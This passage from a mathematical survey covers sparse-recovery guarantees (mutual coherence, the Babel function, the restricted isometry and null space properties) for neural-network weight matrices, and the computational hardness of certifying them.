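If one pair of columns in the random matrix had a cosine of 0.9, as two spellings of the same word might, the guarantee would fall to k = 1, even with the other 511,983,999 pairs unchanged.

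| Matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 | μ | Largest k guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| One that meets the Welch bound, if it exists | 0.0146 | 34 |
| Columns from eight suitable orthonormal bases | 0.0156 | 32 |
| Random directions | about 0.094 | 5 |
| Random directions, with one pair at cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

An average over pairs would hide these differences. The root-mean-square cosine is 0.0156 for random directions and almost the same, 0.0146, for a matrix that meets the Welch bound. One pair with a large cosine among 512 million barely changes it. An average is also not enough for the theorem, because the proof requires a limit on every cosine.

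### The Babel function

The proof above treats every cosine as if it were as large as μ. In most matrices only a few are. The Babel function replaces kμ with the largest total overlap that actually occurs:

μ₁(k) = the largest value of Σ|w_iᵀw_j|, over every column w_i and every set of k other columns w_j.

Tropp calls μ₁(k) the cumulative coherence, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* calls it the ℓ₁-coherence. Computing it means summing each column's k largest absolute cosines with the other columns, then taking the largest sum. The block computation only has to keep the k largest entries for each column instead of a single overall maximum. By definition μ₁(1) = μ, and μ₁(k) is at most kμ.

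Tropp proves that both algorithms recover every k-sparse vector if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

The earlier argument for orthogonal matching pursuit still applies, with small changes. Interference reduces the magnitude of the inner product with w₁ by at most |x₁|μ₁(k − 1), and the inner product with an inactive column has magnitude at most |x₁|μ₁(k), so the condition becomes μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. If every absolute cosine equals μ, as in an equiangular tight frame, this reduces to (2k − 1)μ < 1, and the Babel function gives no improvement over coherence.

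For basis pursuit, Tropp's proof uses a condition on one support at a time, which he calls the exact recovery condition. It holds if, for every inactive column, the coefficients of its least-squares fit by the active columns have absolute values that sum to less than 1. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit then both recover every x with that support. Basis pursuit succeeds because any other solution must use some inactive columns, and replacing each of those with its fit lowers the sum of absolute entries. The condition is nearly necessary for orthogonal matching pursuit. If it fails on some support and k-sparse solutions are unique, the algorithm picks a wrong column at its first step for some x on that support.

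Checking the exact recovery condition on every support of size k would take too long, but the Babel function μ₁ bounds the sum in that condition by μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)) on every such support.

The improvement over μ can be large. Tropp gives an example with infinitely many atoms, each a signal that starts at its own time step and is multiplied by β at every later step. Two atoms that start s steps apart have a cosine of βˢ. With β = 1/5, the coherence is 1/5, which guarantees recovery only up to k = 2. But each atom overlaps noticeably with only a few neighbours, and μ₁(k) stays below 2β/(1 − β) = 1/2 for every k. Both algorithms therefore recover any finite combination of these atoms.

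For random directions, the Babel function improves the guarantee modestly. With d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, a union bound over all columns and all sets of other columns shows that μ₁(6) is almost certainly below 0.46 and μ₁(7) below 0.53. Their sum is below 1, so the guarantee rises from k = 5 to at least 7. The Babel function does not help if one pair of columns has a cosine of 0.9, because μ₁(2) is at least as large as μ₁(1) = μ, so the condition for k = 2 fails whenever μ is 1/2 or more.

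The Babel function also gives a result for vectors that are only approximately sparse, as a network's activations probably are. Tropp shows that if μ₁(k) ≤ 1/3, then for any h, k steps of orthogonal matching pursuit approximate h with an error at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error that any k columns can achieve. In the random example, a coherence of 0.094 is low enough to meet this condition for k = 3, so the error is at most 4.4 times the smallest possible. The result bounds the error in reconstructing h but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm picks the right features.

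### Why the guarantee grows no faster than √d

The Welch bound limits the sparsity k that coherence can guarantee. When n is at least 2d, the fraction (n − d)/(n − 1) is greater than 1/2, so μ is greater than 1/√(2d) and the guaranteed k is below (1 + √(2d))/2. As n grows further, the upper limit on k falls toward (1 + √d)/2. Quadrupling the layer width d therefore only about doubles the largest sparsity that coherence can certify, even if training arranges the columns as well as possible.

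A guarantee for k = 300, enough for an average token in the sparse autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, would need a coherence below 1/599. By the Welch bound, a dictionary of one million atoms could reach that only in more than 264,000 dimensions, and one of 34 million atoms would need more than 355,000. Both are far above 8,192, the largest of Guha's typical widths.

The Babel function has almost the same limit. For k below √(n − 1), μ₁(k) is at least k times the Welch bound, so in the example with 32,000 columns the Babel function cannot give a guarantee for k above 34 either.

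No proof that uses only μ could give a much better guarantee. Let W consist of the 4,096 coordinate directions in 4,096 dimensions, followed by the columns of a Hadamard matrix, which are mutually orthogonal and have entries of 1/64 and −1/64. The coherence is 1/64, which guarantees k = 32. For a suitable Hadamard matrix, some set of 64 coordinate directions has exactly the same sum as some set of 64 Hadamard columns. Two different 64-sparse vectors then give the same h, so no decoder could recover both. A guarantee based only on μ = 1/64 therefore cannot extend to k = 64. Tropp shows that the guarantee cannot be improved at all for matrices with n = d + 1 equiangular columns. The three colours are the smallest interesting case, since their coherence of 1/2 guarantees k = 1 and basis pursuit already fails on yellow.

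A stronger guarantee requires information about groups of columns as well as pairs. In *A Survey on Compressive Sensing*, Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019) note that explicit matrix constructions mostly rely on coherence and so need d to grow with k². They add that random matrices with the restricted isometry property need d to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Why failing the test proves little

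The coherence condition is sufficient but can be far from necessary, as the case k = 1 shows. If all the columns have unit length and no two are equal or negatives of each other, basis pursuit recovers every 1-sparse vector, even if μ is 0.999.

To see why, let h = x_j w_j and let z be any other solution of Wz = h. The length of h is |x_j|, and it is at most the sum of the lengths of the pieces z_i w_i, which equals the sum of the absolute values of z's entries. The two can be equal only if every nonzero piece points in the same direction as h, and w_j is the only column on that line. So the absolute values of z's entries have a strictly larger sum than those of x, and basis pursuit returns x. A coherence of 0.9 in an embedding matrix therefore guarantees only what already follows from the tokens having different directions.

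The guarantee for basis pursuit depends on the columns having unit length. Suppose W has the columns (1, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), and only the first is active, with strength 1. Adding 0.05 times each of the long columns gives the same h with coefficients that sum to 0.1 instead of 1, so basis pursuit returns that solution instead.

The random matrix with 4,096 dimensions shows a similar gap at larger k. Its coherence guarantees k = 5, but the matrix has the largest possible spark with probability one, so h determines every x with up to 2,048 active features.

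Even the matrix with one pair at cosine 0.9 allows recovery beyond its guarantee of k = 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be the close pair. When two features are active, the hardest case is w₁ with some third column w₃, because the inactive w₂ is so similar to w₁. The least-squares fit of w₂ has a coefficient of about 0.9 on w₁. Its coefficient on w₃ is at most about 0.03, because w₃ is nearly orthogonal to the part of w₂ that isn't along w₁. The absolute coefficients sum to about 0.93, which satisfies Tropp's exact recovery condition. The largest sum for any other column is about 0.3 if w₁ and w₂ are both active, and about 0.2 for two ordinary active columns. Both algorithms therefore recover every 2-sparse vector from this matrix, although neither μ nor the Babel function guarantees this.

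*Analysis of Basis Pursuit Via Capacity Sets* (2010) notes more generally that a few strongly dependent columns make the bounds from both μ and the Babel function too pessimistic. Deleting one column of the close pair would restore the guarantee of k = 5, but only for inputs without that column's feature and for a decoder that leaves the column out. It is therefore useful to record which columns produce the largest cosines and how the guarantee changes as they are removed one by one.

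A high cosine does mean that a small error in h is enough to confuse the two features. If w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, an error needs a length of at least 0.71 to bring h as close to w₂ as to w₁. This minimum falls to 0.22 at a cosine of 0.9 and to 0.07 at a cosine of 0.99.

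## The restricted isometry property and what it guarantees

The restricted isometry constant of order k, written δ_k, depends on groups of k columns, whereas mutual coherence depends only on pairs. It can therefore guarantee recovery of signals with more nonzero entries than coherence-based guarantees cover, but it is much harder to compute.

### The constant and its eigenvalues

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define δ_k as the smallest number for which

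(1 − δ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖²

holds for every k-sparse x. If δ_k is 0.1, W changes the squared length of a k-sparse vector by at most 10 percent. Every k-sparse vector is also (k + 1)-sparse, so δ_k never falls as k grows.

Although the definition involves infinitely many vectors, δ_k can be computed from the eigenvalues of finitely many blocks of the Gram matrix. Each set of k columns of W has a k-by-k block containing their inner products. As x ranges over the unit vectors supported on those columns, ‖Wx‖² takes every value from the block's smallest eigenvalue to its largest. If a_k and b_k are the smallest and largest eigenvalues across all such blocks, then δ_k is the larger of 1 − a_k and b_k − 1.

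The six icosahedron directions from the previous section are a small example. Scaled to unit length, any two have an inner product of 1/√5 or −1/√5, so every two-column block has eigenvalues 1 + 1/√5 and 1 − 1/√5, and δ_2 = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. Three-column blocks come in two types. If the product of the three pairwise inner products is positive, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 2/√5. If it is negative, the smallest is 1 − 2/√5, so δ_3 = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The directions (0, 1, φ), (0, 1, −φ) and (1, −φ, 0) are of the second type and largely cancel when added. The vector x with a 1 for each of these directions and 0 elsewhere has squared length 3, but Wx has squared length of about 0.317. Four columns in three dimensions are always dependent, so a_4 = 0 and δ_4 is at least 1.

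The constant depends on the overall scale of W, although the scale has no effect on which x basis pursuit returns from an exact h. Multiplying W by √(2/(a_k + b_k)) gives the smallest possible value,

(b_k − a_k) / (b_k + a_k).

The difference can be large when all the columns share a component. The Gram matrix of sixteen unit columns with pairwise cosines of 0.05 has one eigenvalue of 1.75 and fifteen of 0.95. Rescaling lowers δ_16 from 0.75 to 0.30. A test should therefore report a_k and b_k separately.

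### From the constant to recovery

Any two k-sparse vectors x and x′ satisfy

‖W(x − x′)‖² ≥ (1 − δ_2k)‖x − x′‖²,

so if δ_2k is below 1, h determines every k-sparse x. Conversely, if every 2k columns are independent, a_2k is positive and rescaling brings δ_2k below 1. The condition is thus the spark condition in another form, but the number carries more information. With δ_2k = 0.5, two k-sparse vectors a distance of 1 apart always give activations at least 0.71 apart.

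Recovery by basis pursuit requires a smaller constant, and the null space property explains why. W has this property at sparsity k if, in every nonzero vector v with Wv = 0, any k entries have a smaller absolute sum than all the others together. Basis pursuit needs this property to recover every k-sparse vector. Let p hold any k entries of v and let r hold the rest, with zeros elsewhere. Then p and −r give the same h, so basis pursuit returns p only if p has the smaller absolute sum. The property is also sufficient. Let x be k-sparse and let z be any other solution of Wz = Wx. Then W(x − z) = 0, so the entries of x − z have a larger absolute sum off the support of x than on it. Moving from x to z therefore adds more to the absolute sum outside the support than it can remove inside, so x has the smaller sum.

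Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, supply a lemma that connects this property to δ_2k. If no entry of a vector exceeds α in absolute value, and the absolute entries sum to at most kα, then the vector is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors with entries no larger than α. A short proof with the threshold 1/2 follows:

1. Suppose the null space property fails for some v. Let p hold its k largest entries and r the rest, so that the absolute sum of r is at most that of p.
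2. Let α be the average absolute entry of p. No entry of r exceeds α, so by the lemma r is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors u_i. Each u_i is at most as long as p.
3. Each u_i has its nonzero entries outside the support of p, so p and u_i together occupy at most 2k columns. The inner product of Wp and Wu_i is therefore at most δ_2k‖p‖² in absolute value.
4. Since Wp = −Wr, averaging gives ‖Wp‖² ≤ δ_2k‖p‖². But ‖Wp‖² is at least (1 − δ_2k)‖p‖², so δ_2k must be at least 1/2.

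Hence basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector when δ_2k is below 1/2. Cai and Zhang refine the argument to reach

δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

They also show that no larger threshold works for all k. For any ε > 0 and every k large enough (depending on ε), there is a matrix with δ_2k < 1/√2 + ε for which basis pursuit fails to recover some k-sparse vector.

The same condition covers noisy activations and vectors that are only approximately sparse. Suppose h = Wx + e, where the error e has length at most ε. Among all z for which Wz lies within ε of h, let x̂ be the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries. Then

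‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ D₁ε + D₂σ_k(x)/√k,

where σ_k(x) is the absolute sum of all but the k largest entries of x. Cahill, Chen and Wang (2015), in *The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property*, write out both multipliers from Cai and Zhang's theorem. For example, D₁ = 2√(2(1 + δ_2k)) / (1 − √2·δ_2k).

| δ_2k | D₁, multiplier of the noise | D₂, multiplier of the small entries |
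|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 367 | 155 |

The theorem thus guarantees very little about noisy data for a matrix that barely meets its condition. Even for an ideal matrix, with δ_2k = 0, the guarantee may not be useful for a language model's activations. The sparse autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explain at least 65 percent of the variance. If the other 35 percent counts as noise, the error e is about 0.59 times as long as a typical activation measured from the mean. The theorem then allows an error in x of 1.7 times that activation's length, which is larger than the error from setting every feature to zero.

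Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, prove that if δ_2k is below 1, some ReLU network with two hidden layers and no offsets recovers every k-sparse x from h to any chosen relative accuracy. The theorem does not bound the network's width. One hidden layer is not enough at any width, even for 1-sparse vectors, if strengths can have any size and either sign. At large strengths the offsets stop mattering, and the network's output for h minus its output for −h is then a linear function of h. That difference should equal 2x, but a linear function of h has rank at most d, while x can vary in n independent directions. This argument compares x with −x, so it does not apply to features that are never negative.

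### One close pair is enough to fail

The Gram matrix of two unit columns with cosine c has eigenvalues 1 + |c| and 1 − |c|, so δ_2 equals μ. For larger groups, the Gershgorin argument from the previous section gives δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ and the sharper bound δ_k ≤ μ₁(k − 1), where μ₁ is the Babel function.

δ_k also has a lower bound, which *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) uses in a proof. For any column, δ_k is at least the square root of the sum of the squares of its k − 1 largest absolute cosines with other columns. The lower and upper bounds both follow directly from the Gram matrix. For the icosahedron at k = 3, the lower bound is 0.632 and the upper bound is 0.894, which is the exact value of δ_3.

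The upper bound gives a noise guarantee based on a matrix's coherence, but only for small k. The random matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 has μ ≈ 0.094, so (2k − 1)μ stays below 0.707 only up to k = 4.

Because δ_k never falls as k grows, δ_2k is at least μ for every k. A single pair of columns with a cosine above 0.707 therefore rules out the δ_2k guarantee at every sparsity, including k = 1. Rescaling W or its individual columns does not help, because the ratio of the pair's larger eigenvalue to its smaller one is already lowest when the columns have equal length. It makes sense to check an embedding matrix's largest cosine first, since that takes less than a second and may rule out the guarantee.

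It settles only whether this guarantee applies. Basis pursuit still recovers every 2-sparse vector from the previous section's random matrix with one pair at cosine 0.9. Cai and Zhang also prove a family of conditions,

δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t) for any t ≥ 4/3,

and a larger t tolerates closer pairs. With t = 6, the threshold is 0.913, which a pair at cosine 0.9 does not exceed by itself. However, the condition then has to hold for every group of 6k columns.

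### The null space property without restricted isometry

The condition δ_2k < 1/√2 implies the null space property, since it guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector. The converse fails because multiplying W on the left by an invertible matrix preserves the null space property but can greatly change the restricted isometry constant.

For example, multiplying the third coordinate of all six icosahedron directions by 3 turns (0, 1, φ) and (0, 1, −φ) into (0, 1, 3φ) and (0, 1, −3φ). The cosine between these two is −0.92, so δ_2 is at least 0.92 however the whole matrix is scaled. But basis pursuit still recovers every 1-sparse vector. Folding a normalisation layer's weights into an unembedding matrix rescales coordinates in the same way, so it can change whether the matrix passes a restricted isometry test without changing what basis pursuit recovers from exact data.

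Cahill and colleagues prove that the null space property is a weaker requirement than restricted isometry, because sometimes no M makes the constant small enough. For suitable dimensions, they construct matrices that have the null space property but share their null space with no matrix whose δ_2k is below 1/√2. Such matrices exist even under a stronger form of the property, which requires that the absolute values of any k entries of a null vector sum to at most an arbitrarily small fraction of the sum for the other entries.

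When a suitable M exists, Cahill and colleagues obtain a noise guarantee for the original W, with D₁ replaced by a multiple of D₁·√(n/k)/λ, where λ is the smallest positive singular value of W. If W shrinks some direction almost to zero, λ is small and a little noise along that direction can cause a large error in x. A test of exact recovery can miss this problem.

### Why random matrices pass

Suppose we draw the entries of W independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The standard proof that W has the restricted isometry property first handles one block of k columns and then all of them.

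If a unit vector x is fixed before W is drawn, each coordinate of Wx is Gaussian with variance 1/d, so ‖Wx‖² is the average of d independent squares, each with mean 1. The probability that this average differs from 1 by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−cδ²d) for some constant c. To extend this to every x on the same support, we choose a finite set of unit vectors on that support such that every other unit vector on it is close to one in the set. About Cᵏ vectors are enough, for some constant C. If W nearly preserves their lengths, it nearly preserves the lengths of all vectors on that support.

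There are at most (en/k)ᵏ supports of size k, where e ≈ 2.718. The probability that any block fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, roughly

Cᵏ · (en/k)ᵏ · 2·exp(−cδ²d).

This is small once d exceeds a constant times δ⁻²·k·ln(en/k), the condition Mousavi and colleagues give for Gaussian and random-sign matrices. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* extends the argument to other distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

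When d = 4,096, n = 32,000 and k = 13, the relevant blocks have 26 columns, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁰ of them. A standard inequality for the singular values of Gaussian matrices shows that, after W is rescaled, any given block violates the 1/√2 condition with probability at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability that at least one block violates it is therefore at most about two in a billion. The guarantee of k = 13 modestly improves on the 5 and 7 that coherence and the Babel function gave for a random matrix of this shape. Restricted isometry is mainly useful at larger widths, because its guaranteed k grows almost in proportion to d instead of √d.

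Guarantees of this kind can also be much weaker than what recovery achieves in practice. For Gaussian matrices with half as many rows as columns, Candes and Tao's original theorem covers vectors with up to 0.023 percent of their entries nonzero. In their experiments, linear programming recovered vectors with up to about 17 percent nonzero. The theorem covers every sufficiently sparse vector, while the experiments only sampled some, but Candes and Tao call their own bounds overly pessimistic.

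Whether k can grow in proportion to the width d also depends on the decoder. Mousavi and colleagues report that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector in k steps if δ_{k+1} is below 1/√(k + 1), and that no higher threshold guarantees this. The threshold shrinks as k grows, so substituting it into the formula for d gives a width of order k² log(n/k). Unless the algorithm takes more than k steps, its worst-case guarantee therefore requires the width to grow roughly quadratically with k, as the coherence guarantee does.

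### What learning the columns removes

For a trained matrix, the proof fails at the concentration of ‖Wx‖² on one block, which requires W to be random and independent of x. Training makes the columns depend on the data and on one another, for instance by giving similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, and a block of such tokens can be nearly linearly dependent. Counting the blocks and adding up their failure probabilities are still valid steps, but the proof no longer shows that each probability is tiny.

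The theorem applies to a network's random initial weights if the layer is wide enough. Experiments could not establish with the same certainty that training preserves the restricted isometry property. In the worked case, the sum of failure probabilities over blocks is useful only if each block's probability is below about 10⁻⁹⁰, which no feasible number of training runs could measure.

A theorem can allow some dependence between a matrix's entries if enough randomness remains. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, 2019) studies matrices of the form W = XR, where X is fixed and R is random. Multiplying by X makes the entries within each column correlated. The role of d is played by the stable rank of X, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If the stable rank exceeds a constant times k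 log(n/k), then W has the restricted isometry property with high probability, up to an overall scale.

The stable rank can be far below the number of dimensions. If X multiplies one of 4,096 coordinates by 10 and leaves the others alone, the squared singular values sum to 4,195 and the largest is 100, so the stable rank is about 42. The theorem guarantees no more for this matrix than it would for a random matrix with about 42 rows, so a single dominant direction is enough to remove most of the guarantee. The matrix may still do better than this, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

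Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson also consider columns that depend on each other, motivated by a method that represents a pair of words by multiplying the two word vectors entry by entry. The columns for "red square" and "red circle" both contain the vector for "red", so they are not independent even when the word vectors are. For pairs of words, the theorem requires a stable rank of order k² log(n²/k), where n is the number of words. For groups of three or more, the factor k² becomes k³. The requirement is higher for pairs than for independent columns because the exponent in the failure probability shrinks by a factor of k in the concentration step. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson find it plausible that some such increase is unavoidable, but they do not prove it.

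All these theorems assume word vectors with random, independent entries. Pretrained embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe do not meet that assumption, so the theorems give no reason to expect restricted isometry in them.

### Matrices built without randomness

A trained matrix is fixed, so showing that it has the restricted isometry property requires an argument about that particular matrix. Mathematicians have found this hard even for matrices they design themselves. Every explicit construction before 2010 relied on low coherence, and the bound δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ establishes the property only for k up to the order of √d.

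Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems*, were the first to pass this limit. They chose columns whose complex-valued inner products partly cancel when summed over groups. The Gershgorin bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it adds up absolute values. In their construction, k grows like d raised to a power that Kümmerle and Mixon list as 1/2 + 5.51 × 10⁻²⁸. Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan (2021), in *Explicit RIP matrices*, raised the exponent to 1/2 + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, ignoring constant factors, k reaches twice √d only when d has about 3.7 million digits.

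In July 2026, the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still described Bourgain and colleagues' approach as the only one to pass sparsity √d without assuming an unproved conjecture. One such conjecture concerns the Paley equiangular tight frame, a matrix built from number theory with about twice as many columns as rows. *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a list of open problems, includes the question of whether this matrix satisfies the restricted isometry property at sparsity levels above √d.

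In November 2026, Kümmerle and Mixon published a construction with exponent 2/3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the result in one attempt. Kümmerle and Mixon then worked out why the proof works, and AI agents formalised the paper's theorems in the proof checker Lean.

The proof bounds δ_k using the absolute cosines between columns, without relying on cancellation. The columns correspond to points of a graph, and the absolute cosine of two columns is about d^(−1/3) if their points are joined and about d^(−2/3) if they are not. A group of k columns could contain about k²/2 joined pairs, but the proof selects columns so that every such group contains at most about k^(3/2). The large cosines then contribute roughly √k·d^(−1/3) to δ_k, apart from logarithmic factors, and the small ones at most k·d^(−2/3). Both contributions are small as long as k stays well below d^(2/3).

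Kümmerle and Mixon also prove that if a bound on δ_k would still hold after replacing every cosine by its absolute value, it cannot show that δ_k tends to zero once k reaches the order of d^(2/3). Their inequality implies that, for unit columns with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, any proof that δ_2k < 1/√2 for k above 93 must use the signs of the cosines. The coherence bound establishes δ_2k < 1/√2 only up to k = 24, even for a matrix that meets the Welch bound.

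The new matrices have no direct use at the width of a real network, because with the sparsity used in the proof, k exceeds √d only when d is around 10⁶⁰. But they show that low coherence is a poor guide to restricted isometry in larger groups of columns. Their coherence of about d^(−1/3) is far above the Welch bound, and the coherence theorem would guarantee restricted isometry only for k up to about half of d^(1/3). The previous section's example of coordinate directions combined with Hadamard columns has much lower coherence, yet it contains a set of 128 columns, out of 8,192, that are linearly dependent.

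For larger k, δ_k depends mainly on how the large cosines are arranged. A cluster of columns in which most pairs have large cosines raises δ_k quickly, while scattered pairs have a limited effect. If a learned embedding places related tokens in such clusters, it contains the dense groups that Kümmerle and Mixon's selection of columns avoids.

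## Why the restricted isometry property is hard to certify

A matrix with one column for each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10³⁸ sets of ten columns. Computing δ_10 from its definition requires the eigenvalues of the Gram block for every set, which would take about 10²² years at a billion blocks per second. A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, since route planners quickly find the shortest of astronomically many routes between two cities. For restricted isometry, however, complexity theorists have strong evidence that no fast algorithm works for every matrix, or even for most random matrices once the set size k is large.

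### Exact certification

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix satisfies the property for a given k and δ. Unless P = NP, no method can always decide this in time bounded by a fixed power of the matrix's size. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) independently proved the same hardness result in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*. They also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the null space constant α_k, the largest share of the sum of absolute values that k entries can hold in any nonzero vector that W sends to zero. The null space property holds exactly when α_k is below 1/2.

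Both proofs rely on how hard it is to find a small set of dependent columns. Tillmann and Pfetsch show that this is at least as hard as finding a clique, a group of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Their matrix has one column per edge, with a 1 in the rows of the edge's two endpoints. Below these they add rows of powers of large integers, which keep the columns independent wherever the number of nonzero rows allows it.

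For a clique of five points, the construction adds four rows. The columns for the clique's ten edges have nonzero entries in only nine rows, five for the points and the four added ones, so they must be linearly dependent. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that any ten columns that don't come from such a clique are independent, and so is every smaller set. A fast method for finding small dependent sets would therefore find cliques, which is NP-hard.

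Bandeira and colleagues then reduce the problem of detecting k dependent columns to that of checking the restricted isometry property for a given δ. They scale an integer matrix down until it lengthens no vector, so only the lower inequality in the definition of δ_k can fail. If some k columns are dependent, the matrix sends a nonzero k-sparse vector to zero, and the inequality fails for every δ below 1. If no k columns are dependent, every k-by-k Gram block of the unscaled matrix has a positive integer determinant, which is therefore at least 1. The determinant is the product of the block's eigenvalues, which have a known upper bound, so after scaling the smallest eigenvalue is at least some computable positive ε. With δ = 1 − ε, the scaled matrix satisfies the property exactly when no k columns are dependent.

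For a matrix with 10 rows, 20 columns and 8-bit entries, the formula in the proof gives ε = 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. The basis pursuit guarantee needs δ_2k below 0.707, so the theorem is about values of δ far too close to 1 to be useful. The result for α_k has much the same weakness, because it relies on the fact that α_k equals 1 exactly when some k columns are dependent, whereas basis pursuit depends on whether α_k is below 1/2.

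### Approximate certification

Someone testing a weight matrix would probably need only a rough answer that separates matrices that satisfy the property by a wide margin from those that fall far short of it.

Natarajan and Wu (2014), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, give evidence that even this is hard. They take a graph in which every point has r neighbours and build a matrix W with one unit-length column per point. Two columns have inner product −1/r if their points are joined and 0 otherwise. Let x have a 1 for each point in a small group and 0 elsewhere. Then ‖Wx‖²/‖x‖² is the share of the group's edges that lead out of the group. If nearly all the edges stay inside the group, its columns nearly cancel when added.

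The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis states that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a small group of vertices that keeps almost all its edges inside from graphs in which every small group sends almost all its edges outside. Natarajan and Wu show that if the hypothesis is true, then for any constant C and any small δ, no fast method can distinguish matrices that satisfy the restricted isometry property at sparsity k with constant δ from matrices that violate it at sparsity k/C even with constant 1 − δ. They describe the truth of the hypothesis as uncertain.

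*Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Weed, 2018) shows that even approximate certification is hard, assuming only that P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a matrix. In the puzzle, exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. The sparse vectors that the matrix shrinks most correspond to true-or-false assignments, and the amount of shrinkage depends on how many clauses an assignment violates. The result covers every δ between 0 and 1 and matrices with many more columns than rows. However, it only rules out very accurate approximation, because the two values of k that a method would have to distinguish differ by less than one part in ten billion. The paper leaves open whether larger gaps are also hard to distinguish.

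### Random matrices

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for almost every matrix that arises in practice. *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) therefore studies certifiers that never accept a matrix without the property but accept at least two thirds of random matrices. Coherence gives a fast certifier when d is at least of order k² log n. Random matrices have the property with high probability once d is of order k log n, so the question is whether some fast certifier works for d between these two orders.

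*Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Koiran and Zouzias, 2012) connects certification to the problem of detecting a hidden clique in a random graph. If each pair of N points is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique, or group of points that are all joined to each other, has only about 2 log₂ N points. The task is to detect a larger clique that someone has added by joining every pair in a secretly chosen group. If this clique has many more than √N points, the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix reveal it. If it has N^c points for some c below 1/2, most researchers believe no fast method can detect it.

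Koiran and Zouzias build columns whose inner products are 0.3/√N for pairs joined in a graph and −0.3/√N for the others. A clique of k vertices then gives a k-sparse unit vector x with ‖Wx‖² = 1 + 0.3(k − 1)/√N. A hidden clique affects only the signs of the cosines, so it cannot be detected from coherence or the Babel function, which depend only on absolute values.

If hidden cliques are hard to detect, no fast method can approximate δ_k to within any constant factor. However, the values of δ_k in this proof shrink to zero as the matrices grow. Koiran and Zouzias point out that a fast method might still distinguish very small constant values of δ_k from constant values above 0.1. Their earlier paper, *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011), obtains a gap that does not shrink, but it relies on a less established assumption about dense subgraphs.

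Wang and colleagues extend the hardness result to matrices with independent random entries. Under an assumption weaker than the usual one about hidden cliques, no fast certifier works throughout the range where d grows more slowly than about k². The result also requires δ to shrink to zero.

Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction for Gaussian matrices in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*. They compare an ordinary Gaussian matrix with one whose rows they have shrunk along a hidden sparse vector x, which makes Wx unusually short, so the property fails. A certifier has to tell the two apart. They prove that no polynomial in the matrix entries can do so reliably if its degree is much smaller than k²/d. Evaluating a polynomial of degree D takes about n^D time, which suggests that certification takes about n^(k²/d) time, ignoring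 logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The step from low-degree polynomials to all fast algorithms relies on the low-degree conjecture, which *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes as the belief that, for a certain class of problems, all fast algorithms fail if low-degree polynomials do. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) has since refuted one precise version, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the standard one for polynomial time. Ding and colleagues used an informal version limited to "natural" problems, so the counterexamples don't directly contradict them. Their theorem about polynomials doesn't depend on the conjecture. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026), which appeared a month after Mao's paper, still treats low-degree bounds as convincing evidence of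 hardness for natural problems.

| Result | What no fast method can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bandeira and colleagues; Tillmann and Pfetsch | Decide exactly whether δ_k is at most a given value | P ≠ NP |
| Weed | Approximate δ_k or the largest valid k very accurately | P ≠ NP |
| Natarajan and Wu | Tell matrices that pass easily from ones that fail badly | Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis |
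| Koiran and Zouzias | Approximate δ_k to within a constant factor | Hidden cliques are hard to detect |
| Wang and colleagues | Certify random matrices when d is well below k² and δ is tiny | Dense subgraphs are hard to detect |
| Ding and colleagues | Certify Gaussian matrices when d is well below k², for any fixed δ | Low-degree conjecture, informal version |

An algorithm from Koiran and Zouzias matches the running time in the last row. It computes δ_m exactly for some small m and then uses the inequality

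δ_k ≤ δ_m (k − 1)/(m − 1),

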